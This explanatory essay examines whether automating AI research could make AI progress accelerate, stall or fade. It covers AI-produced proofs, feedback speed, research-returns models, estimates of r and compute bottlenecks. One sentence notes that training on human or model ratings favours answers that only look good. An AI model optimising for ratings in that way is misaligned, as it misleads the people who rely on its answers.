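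The invariant subspace problem is more abstract. A Hilbert space extends ordinary geometry, usually to infinitely many dimensions, and an operator moves its points around linearly. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on such a space has an invariant subspace, a smaller region (like a line or plane through the origin) whose points all stay inside it when the operator moves them. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper by Claude that proves the answer is no.

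CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) reports that Claude began with a September draft from OpenAI, which it read on 5 November, and had a proof by 14 November. Claude built an operator with no invariant subspace as the limit of operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, with copies joined by tiny disturbances. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes OpenAI's weaker result, an operator with no hyperinvariant subspace. A hyperinvariant subspace is one that is also invariant under every other operator that commutes with the first. Fewer subspaces are hyperinvariant, so it is easier to build an operator that has none.

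Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask, so a correct proof of an easier statement would pass. In Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), outside auditors therefore checked the statement as well as the proof. They found that the statement matched the Hilbert-space problem, and the proof passed three separate checkers. The result contradicts two 2023 papers that argued for the opposite answer, including one by Per Enflo, who had built the first counterexample for a broader class of spaces.

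The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he worked on it with Claude, which he said "far outpaced" him near the end. Lean specialists certified the proof's 17 million lines of code within about a day. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), so no one could have written it out for Claude to imitate.

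Some mathematicians have been less impressed by parts of this record. In July 2026, Alpöge posted a counterexample that Claude had found to the Jacobian conjecture, an almost 90-year-old claim about when certain functions can be reversed. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that we learned essentially nothing from this, because there are very many formulas to try and machines are good at trying them (quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*). That may be fair for a counterexample that fits in one formula, but it applies much less to the later results. Showing that an operator on an infinite-dimensional space has no invariant subspace takes a proof, and the results on 3SUM and the Riemann hypothesis aren't counterexamples that a search could find.

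A better objection is that AI mostly recombines human ideas. Anthropic says Claude combined several published results in an earlier step towards the Riemann hypothesis. This raised the share of the relevant zeros proven to lie where Riemann predicted from 41.6% to 67.2%. Researchers who examined OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement, also found many familiar ideas in it. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that people had toyed with these ideas but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. At first glance, he thought the full Riemann proof was different.

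AI trained on human work can outdo the people who produced that work, at least where a reliable checker is available. Such AI clearly still depends on what people have written, but people also build new mathematics out of old mathematics. A system that combines their ideas in ways none of them managed has passed them at that task.

### Fields without a cheap checker

The futurist Ramez Naam defends a narrower version of the stall, closer to uneven progress than to a complete stop. He accepts that AI is already superhuman at some games and is becoming so in the most formal parts of mathematics. In such fields, software can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers almost perfectly, without waiting for people or the physical world. He doesn't expect the same in every field. Today's models need far more training data than people do, struggle to learn reliably from experience,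 and fail in surprising ways at tasks that people find easy. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology has.

Slow feedback is the simplest reason for this unevenness. Suppose a model needs 10,000 graded attempts to learn some skill. If a computer can check each attempt in ten seconds, a thousand computers can check them all in under two minutes. If each attempt is a week-long experiment on living cells, and a laboratory can run 100 at once, the same training will take almost two years. Chan and colleagues give biology as an example of a field where AI may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world.

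Other fields have no reliable checker, fast or slow. No program can mark a business strategy or a political judgement right or wrong, so developers rely on ratings by people or other models. Training then favours whatever gets high ratings, including answers that only look good. This problem gets worse as answers become harder to judge.

Slow feedback matters less when a system has higher sample efficiency, meaning it learns more from a given amount of data. In the biology example, a model that needed only 100 attempts would finish in a week. People show that much better sample efficiency is possible. Transformer notes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while the robotaxi company Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more to train its cars. The comparison is a little unfair because the teenager has already spent years learning how objects move and how other people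 behave, but it also illustrates how prior learning can reduce the practice needed to learn a new skill.

Davidson, now at Forethought, thinks AI will probably close this gap quickly. He argues that if an AI could rapidly learn AI research, law and video games, it would probably have found a general way of learning that also works elsewhere. It might then need only a little data from the physical world. Developers also have a strong incentive to buy whatever data is missing, and they already spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers.

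Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Transformer that better sample efficiency can't make up for data that doesn't exist. AI research involves many skills that people learn on the job and rarely write down, such as judging which experiments are worth running or keeping a huge computing cluster working. Reed expects that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, explained their work aloud and answered an AI's questions, it would still take months to collect enough data to begin, the first attempt to use it would fail, and developers would need more time to learn how to train on such recordings. He thinks delays like these could stretch takeoff by several years. He also doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing new approaches to AI, which better sample efficiency may require.

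Most of Reed's argument supports a delay rather than a lasting stall. An AI that needs three years of recordings to learn chipmaking will still learn it. His doubt about new approaches is a stronger reason to expect a lasting stall, because AI limited to today's training methods might stay weak wherever feedback is slow.

Whether progress stalls near human level therefore depends a great deal on whether the results of AI research can be checked. Many of them can. An AI can change a training method, run it on a small model and measure whether the model improves, and Chan and colleagues give this as a reason why AI might get around the shortage of data in AI research. But a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and people learn to choose good research directions partly from projects that take months. AI companies' own records so far show that AI needs a lot of human help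 with research tasks.

If AI became superhuman only in fields where results can be checked, the effects would still be large. One such field is finding flaws in software, since an attack either works or doesn't. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond to superhuman AI in other fields.

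### Why a plateau at human quality wouldn't be quiet

Even if AI stops improving once it matches expert researchers, it could still do far more research than people do now, because developers can run many copies of a model as soon as they have trained it.

To estimate how many, Chan and colleagues start with OpenAI, which has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as one researcher's working day. The size of the workforce is then

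10^13 tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers.

That is 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ today. Chan and colleagues allow for the number of tokens per researcher-day being ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

This calculation assumes that expert-level AI would need about as much compute to run as today's models. If it needed 100 times as much, the company could run 200,000 researchers instead of 20 million. The estimate also uses all of the company's capacity for running models, though most companies would want to keep serving their customers. A tenth of the capacity would still support 2 million researchers. The weakest part is probably the number of tokens assumed for a day's work, because a model that writes for eight hours hasn't necessarily done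 what an expert would do in that time.

Claude used 16 million tokens in its work on 3SUM, roughly equivalent to 32 days of work by one researcher at 5 × 10^5 tokens a day. A company that could generate 10^13 tokens a day could run about 600,000 sessions of that length every day, if the model cost no more per token. Very few of those sessions would produce a discovery on that scale, but progress wouldn't depend on all of them doing so.

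The AI workforce would also keep growing after the AIs stopped becoming more capable. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running AI of a given ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Some of the drop comes from cheaper hardware, but much comes from better software. Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed budget would pay for 100 times as many AI researchers after a little over two years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

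Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. Researchers who work at the same time also often duplicate each other's efforts, and later discoveries may be harder to make than earlier ones.

In fields where answers can be checked, though, making many attempts can partly make up for the low quality of each. If each independent attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a success, and checking will identify it. Developers can then train the next model on the successful attempts, so AI would be unlikely to stay at human level in those fields for long. In biology, the same workforce could propose millions of experiments in a day, but it would have to wait for laboratories to run them.

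## When does AI improving AI speed up, and when does it fade?

Millions of AIs doing research would speed up progress as soon as they started. Progress would then keep accelerating, as I. J. Good assumed, only if AI got better at research faster than research got harder. Research gets harder because each improvement uses up an idea, and the ideas that remain tend to be harder to find.

Most attempts to compare the two use a model the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. The model leaves out a lot, including the compute researchers need for experiments, but it shows exactly what has to be true for progress to accelerate.

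### The standard model

A is the quality of AI software. Researchers usually measure it by training efficiency, so if a developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute, A has doubled. E is effective research labour, which adds up the work of people and AI systems. In the model, A improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

The exponent λ shows how much faster research goes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. Researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating, so the theory normally limits λ to 1 or less. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

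β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time A doubles. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has taken ever more research, so β is well above 0 there.

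If β is above 0, a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress in percentage terms. Other industries have kept up their pace by hiring more researchers. AI research is unusual because AI can do the research itself, so better software also enlarges the research workforce.

Suppose AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues consider two kinds of software improvement. If new software halves the compute needed to run AI, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles along with A. If it instead makes training twice as efficient, the developer gets a more capable AI rather than more copies. They assume that this also doubles effective labour, but call the assumption potentially questionable. No one has a good way to estimate how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth.

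In both cases E equals some constant k times A. Substituting kA for E gives

dA/dt = k^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate becomes k^λ A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, A grows exponentially, which means by the same percentage every year.

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. Some papers instead use the growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when r is. Ord and some others call this exponent r, so an "r of 1.4" can mean different things in different papers.

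The ratio also determines how much labour it takes to keep A growing at a constant rate. If r is 1.4, each doubling of A requires about 1.6 times as much labour. Under full automation, doubling A also doubles the labour supply, so growth speeds up. If r is 0.7, that doubled supply falls short of the roughly 2.7 times as much labour required, and growth slows.

### Two worked examples

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from past AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software alone now takes to double training efficiency.

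Now suppose λ = 0.7 and β = 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^−0.3, or about 0.81, so each doubling takes about 23% longer than the one before.

| Doubling of A | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.7, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 5.5 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 6.8 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 10.3 months |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 23.8 months |
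| All nine | about 17 months | about 107 months |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times as good. At a constant pace, they would take about 40 months. In the accelerating case, they take about 17 months, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. In the fading case, they take almost nine years, and by then progress has slowed to less than a sixth of its original pace.

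These times are all proportional to the length of the first doubling, which is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. That is a doubling about every nine months. This measure covers only one old model's ability to predict text, but if nine months were right for software as a whole, the tenfold speed-up would take almost three years instead of 17 months.

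Progress can also be fast before it fades. The examples start at today's pace, but full automation could raise the pace a lot on its own. If it multiplies effective research labour by 100 almost overnight, and λ is 0.7, research becomes about 25 times as fast and the first doubling takes less than a week. Progress then fades, but A doubles about 15 times in 17 months before the pace falls back to near today's. At today's pace, those doublings would take more than five years. Research might well run short of compute for experiments before then, but an r below 1 doesn't by itself rule out a fast takeoff.

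### Where the estimates of r come from

The averages in the first example come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill used past progress in three areas of AI research to estimate how software improvements depended on the amount of research labour, which they measured by counting the people who published papers in each area.

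When the number of researchers and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of researchers. If researchers double every 18 months and efficiency doubles every 12, r is 1.5. Real data are less regular, which makes it possible to estimate λ and β separately, but not very precisely.

Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas. The 90% credible intervals, which should each have a 90% chance of containing the true value, were much wider: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The central estimates favour acceleration, but two of the three intervals include values below 1, which would mean that progress fades.

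The estimates may also be too high, because developers used far more compute each year during the period Ho and Whitfill studied, and some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from compute. For example, suppose that doubling labour alone makes research 1.4 times as fast, that doubling compute alone does the same, and that compute doubles twice for every doubling of labour. Someone who looks only at labour will see research become 2.8 times as fast each time labour doubles, and will conclude that λ is 1.5. If compute then stops growing, λ is only 0.5. With β at 1, r falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and the predicted acceleration disappears.

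Compute can also affect how valuable a discovery appears. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly improves efficiency in large training runs but does much less in small ones. Without growth in compute, researchers would have gained less from the same idea. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen with a roughly fixed stock of chips, so estimates based on past progress, which came with growing compute, will tend to be too high.

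Using author counts to measure labour adds another error, which could bias r in either direction. A narrow definition of the field leaves out contributors from neighbouring fields, while a broad one includes people who played no part in the progress. Miscounting by a constant factor doesn't affect r, because only the growth rate of labour matters. But suppose the number of authors doubled every 18 months while the true amount of labour, including engineers who never publish, doubled every 12. If efficiency also doubled every 12 months, r would be 1, but the author count would give 1.5.

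The average λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, and ten times as many make it 25 times as fast. A larger field may benefit from more specialisation, but the theory normally assumes that duplicated work outweighs this benefit. The compute problem probably explains much of the high estimate.

Steady growth in the data is better evidence about r, the ratio of λ to β, than about either number, so it isn't quite fair to lower λ to 1 and leave β at 1.01, which would put r just under 1. If r stays at about 1.4 and λ is 1, β must be about 0.72. Progress still accelerates, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is again 1.4, but the speed-up takes more than two and a half years. So even people who agree on r can disagree about how quickly an intelligence explosion would develop.

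Some other weaknesses in the estimates suggest the true r may be higher. Most estimates cover only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out gains from later training and better tools. Large gains in ability may also be worth more than the equivalent number of extra researchers. The estimates also measure training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs them. Chan and colleagues say it is unknown whether research effort has similar returns for both kinds of efficiency.

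Economists have also mostly tested this kind of model on industries that grow by a few per cent a year, so applying an exponent from that data to growth of several hundred per cent a year is a big extrapolation. Overall, an r above 1 is plausible, perhaps somewhat more likely than not, but the 17-month figure is better read as an example of what the model implies than as a forecast.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

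So far these calculations assume that AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, better AI adds less to total research labour. Suppose a 1% rise in A raises E by only s%. Progress then accelerates if sλ > β, or equivalently if s > 1/r. If r is 1.4, s has to be above about 0.7. So a feedback loop that will be strong enough to accelerate progress under full automation can be too weak to do so today.

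Cunningham and colleagues give a more general version of the condition. They trace every route by which better software affects the rate of further improvement. Each step on a route has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the next quantity when the previous one rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each route to get its strength, then add up the strengths of all the routes. If the total is above 1, AI progress accelerates even if human labour and compute don't grow, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

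In the standard model, better software affects further progress in only two ways. It makes the next improvement harder to find, which contributes 1 − β, and it makes AI better at research, which contributes λ under full automation. The sum is p = 1 + λ − β, so this is the same test as before.

Researchers can apply the general version to today's partly automated research. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They find that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

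These percentages are easier to interpret in terms of time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured in human working time. By an Epoch AI rule of thumb that Naam cites, the time horizon roughly doubles with every five ECI points. Five gains of 15% compound to a factor of about 2, so research productivity would have to double every time the time horizon doubled. Five gains of 9% compound to a gain of about 54%.

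By this estimate the loop isn't self-sustaining yet, but it is close, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising. They call the calculation rough. Engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them, and an engineer who writes code twice as fast doesn't necessarily make discoveries twice as fast. METR (2026) explains in a July note that its researchers did the work to help forecast whether AI's already rapid progress will accelerate.

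A loop that passed this test might still improve AI unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between "narrow" abilities, which help AI optimise its own training, and "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Better algorithms could greatly improve the narrow abilities but do much less for the broad ones. AI research would then accelerate with little benefit elsewhere.

### Naam's calculation

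In September 2026, Naam calculated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, a much more pessimistic result. He expects fully autonomous AI research to arrive at some point, but doubts it will produce runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI. His October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reports that the company used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If tokens were a good measure of research labour and experiments a good measure of research output, λ would be about 0.1, because 124^0.1 is about 1.6. With β at 1, r would also be about 0.1, ten times too low for progress to speed up. This calculation is cruder than a full estimate of the loop, but it shows how figures like OpenAI's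 lead to such a low answer.

At the other extreme, Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 means that doubling effective labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Naam objects that this is an assumption about what extra researchers would achieve, not a measurement of AI agents' output. He makes the same objection to Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's model, in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. The 2.6 figure does come from historical data, but the data cover people, whose numbers and computing power grew together.

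The two sides therefore differ mainly on the return to extra AI labour. With β near 1, the loop sustains itself only if λ is at least about 1, and 1.40 is above that threshold while 0.1 is below it. Naam argues in a follow-up that adding more agents in parallel gives especially poor returns on hard problems.

But OpenAI's figures are a poor guide to what would happen under full automation. Token use can rise because staff give AI more routine work or because models think for longer, and neither is the same as hiring more researchers. Experiments also need chips, and people still decided which ones were worth running. If those people were already busy, the number of experiments couldn't rise much even if token use did. In that case, the low number reflects a limit on human attention, which full automation would remove, though the limit on chips would remain. A count of experiments also doesn't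 show whether they were better chosen or more ambitious than before.

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is within a factor of two of the threshold, while Naam's is off by a factor of five to ten, though both describe AI research as it is now. Engineers' reports probably overstate how much AI helps them, and experiments per researcher probably understate it, so the true benefit may be somewhere in between. The argument depends on how much faster software improves when the number of capable AI researchers doubles and the stock of chips stays the same, which no one has measured.

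The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude that an intelligence explosion is unlikely, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a summary of the debate on Noah Smith's economics blog, Noahpinion. They estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't settle the question, because Ho and Whitfill's average β of 1.01 also means that ideas quickly get harder to find, yet their central estimates of r are all above 1.

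The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion also quotes, emphasises the speed of AI researchers rather than their number. He estimates that an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human one, because it works about ten times as fast and doesn't stop at night or at weekends. One researcher who thinks 50 times as fast can use each result to choose what to do next, whereas 50 people working at the same time will often duplicate each other's work. If better software mostly makes AI researchers faster, λ may therefore be closer to 1 than experience with larger teams suggests, although faster thinking doesn't shorten the experiments themselves.

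### Acceleration without infinity

If p is above 1, the standard model has the odd consequence that software quality becomes infinite in a finite time. In the first worked example, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months. In the model, research reaches ten times its original pace after 17 months, and software quality becomes infinite two months later. On a graph, A approaches a vertical line that it never crosses, called a vertical asymptote. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this case, which is much stricter than the usual meaning.

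No real process would reach infinity, and Ord shows that even in theory the asymptote depends partly on the equation people choose. When dA/dt is a power of A, all faster-than-exponential growth ends in an asymptote. With other equations, growth can be faster than exponential without having one.

Ord's example is

dA/dt = A log A

Here the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is faster than any exponential. To see that A still never reaches infinity, let x be log A. The growth rate of A is also the rate at which x rises, so dx/dt = x. This means that x grows exponentially, and

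A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

where A₀ is the starting value. If A starts at 10, it is about 520 after one unit of time, about 25 million after two, and about 10^20 after three. That is extraordinarily fast, but A is finite at every date.

The general test for an asymptote is whether the times taken by each small increase in A add up to a finite number as A goes to infinity. When A is growing at a rate f(A), a small increase dA takes dA/f(A). The total is finite for A^1.001 but infinite for A log A. A growth rate like A log A could arise if the number of AI researchers grew with A and each became slightly more productive as the population grew, because they could use each other's results. Ord admits that this is a narrow range of cases, and that even mild duplication, or ideas becoming slightly harder to find, could push growth out of it.

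A more important reason to doubt the asymptote is that AI improves in steps. An AI system has to do research, and someone or something has to use the results to build a better system, before the better system can start work. The time this takes is the generation time. The standard model leaves it out, as if every improvement made all AI researchers better as soon as it was discovered.

Suppose that A increases by A² in each generation. Starting from 2, it goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then more than 3 million. If A grew continuously, with dA/dt equal to A², it would become infinite in a finite time. But if each generation takes a month, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite. The same is true if generations get shorter but never shorter than some minimum, such as a day.

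For an asymptote, infinitely many generations must fit into a finite time, so the generation time must approach zero quickly enough. If the second generation takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time grows without limit. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, the total time is finite, and A reaches infinity within it even if each generation adds only the same fixed amount.

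The worked example can be rerun with the same λ of 1.40, β of 1.01 and starting pace, but with a more realistic generation time. If each AI system does research for three months before a better one replaces it, the 512-fold improvement takes about 27 months instead of 17. There is no longer an asymptote at 19 months or at any later date, but progress still accelerates. By the end of the third year, each three-month generation makes the software almost 20 times as good.

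Generation time also differs from doubling time. Even if every generation takes the same time, the doubling time can shrink towards zero, because each generation may bring more doublings than the last. Ord therefore recommends that regulators consider asking leading AI companies to report how long their generations take, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning, as well as how fast their models improve.

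Short-term measurements can't show whether growth is heading for a vertical asymptote. AI could improve by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after without heading for one. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but never infinite. Crossing Cunningham and colleagues' threshold wouldn't show that the acceleration would last either, since the elasticities can change as AI improves. They accept this, and describe possible growth spurts that later end.

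Whether AI progress is accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs, for example, have gained rating points at a fairly steady rate, which looks linear. But ratings are logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. A claim that AI ability is growing faster than exponentially therefore means little without a reason to prefer the scale it uses. Ord also notes that when A measures efficiency, the standard model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter whenever that would help more.

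Ord expects generation times to fall a long way and then level off. AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Better pre-training takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. AI may shorten these times considerably, but probably not to zero.

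If so, and if each generation improves AI by a similar percentage, growth would go through several phases. It would start out exponential, at the pace of human researchers. As AI took over more of the work and generations got shorter, growth would become faster than exponential. Once generations were as short as they could get, growth would be exponential again, but at a much higher rate, until AI approached some limit and leveled off. The growth rate rises only while generations are getting shorter, but the resulting speed could still be dangerous. If AI research settled at ten times its human pace, each year would bring a decade of progress.

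## Could a shortage of compute for experiments stop the acceleration?

In the standard model, research speeds up whenever AI researchers become more numerous or more capable. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Many promising changes to a training method turn out to do nothing, and the usual way to find out is to train one model with the change and one without it. If a company's AI workforce grew a thousandfold but it had no more chips, most of the new researchers would soon be waiting for results.

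If AI researchers had to wait for compute, they could use the time to plan better experiments, so research would still speed up at first. But once they were learning as much as possible from every chip, adding more researchers wouldn't help. Since ideas get harder to find, each improvement would also take more experiments than the last, and progress would slow down again. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, though he ultimately doesn't find it convincing.

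The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experiments, as the standard model does. It covers only how AI labour replaces human labour, although its author accepts that a shortage of compute for experiments could delay progress.

### Thinking and testing share the same chips

A company that has automated its research needs chips to run both the AI researchers and their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat these as separate inputs, because a shortage of either could slow research. They cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of released models. That balance may be changing, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no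 public figures on how large that share is at any company.

A company can move chips between running AI researchers and running experiments. If better software reduces the compute each AI researcher needs, the company can run the same number of them on fewer chips and use the rest for experiments. But the gain is limited. If half the chips already run experiments, moving the other half over would at most double the number of experiments, and would leave no chips for the AI researchers who read the results.

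### How a fixed input limits speed

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labour and Y is the speed of research. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour at the starting point. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the other can speed up research.

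Suppose K and L both start at 1, so that Y is also 1, and then L grows without limit while K stays fixed. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so the labour term disappears and Y approaches a^(1/ρ). With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, the limit is 2^2.5, so even an unlimited number of perfect researchers couldn't make research more than about 5.7 times as fast as it was at the start.

| ρ | σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Limit |
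|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 1,000 | none |

A tenfold increase in labour has a fairly similar effect whatever the value of ρ, but the effect of a millionfold increase depends enormously on ρ. This makes ρ hard to estimate from ordinary experience and very important in a takeoff.

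Davidson quotes Epoch AI researchers who used an estimate from US manufacturing, where σ is about 0.7 and ρ about −0.4, and concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Other estimates for the wider economy put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15, which implies limits from about 2 to about 100.

The limit also depends heavily on a. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, a equals compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about two-thirds for a leading AI company. Raising a from one-half to two-thirds lowers the limit from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2.

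A limit on research speed stops runaway growth but still allows a burst of progress. Suppose AI labour is effectively unlimited from the start, λ and β are both 1, and efficiency would double every 4.5 months at the original pace. If the limit is 32 times the original pace, research starts at that speed. Each doubling of efficiency then halves the growth rate, so progress returns to its original pace after five doublings. Those doublings take about six months, instead of almost two years at the original pace. If the limit is 5.7 times the original pace, the burst lasts about five months and produces just under a year's worth of ordinary progress.

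Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how σ changes the condition for an explosion with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in the standard model. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share must be above 1. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

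In the middle case, where σ is 1, r has to be above 3 for AI progress to accelerate if labour's share is one-third. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their central estimates of r by three, which puts all of them below 1. Davidson also considers this case, but judges the returns to research comfortably high enough for an explosion.

### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They used the fact that a company trying to keep its costs down will buy more of whatever becomes cheaper. How far it shifts towards the cheaper input shows how well that input replaces the other. If w is the wage, r_c is the price of a unit of compute and H is the number of staff, then

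ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r_c) + a constant

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, the company buys about three times as much compute per employee, so compute's share of its budget falls. If σ is 2, it buys 100 times as much, and compute's share rises.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, in 27 observations that each describe one company in one year. Wages come from financial statements where available, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Compute prices are what cloud providers charged to rent out the chips each company was probably using.

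With raw compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that compute and labour replace each other easily. When they instead used the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest training run, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

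| Version of the estimate | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wage levels to reduce bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The two versions give different results because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more compute per employee, as they would if compute could replace labour. But the largest training runs grew faster than chip prices fell, so experiments of that size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies apparently kept paying for them anyway instead of replacing them with more staff.

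Neither version is very convincing. If the raw-compute version were right, adding the size of the largest training runs to the calculation shouldn't change σ, but σ changes completely. The raw-compute version is also less robust than it looks. Whitfill and Wu call their results qualitatively similar in every test, but one test gives 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold from 2.58. Taken literally, 0.89 means compute and labour are weak complements, with a speed limit of about 325 if a is 0.5.

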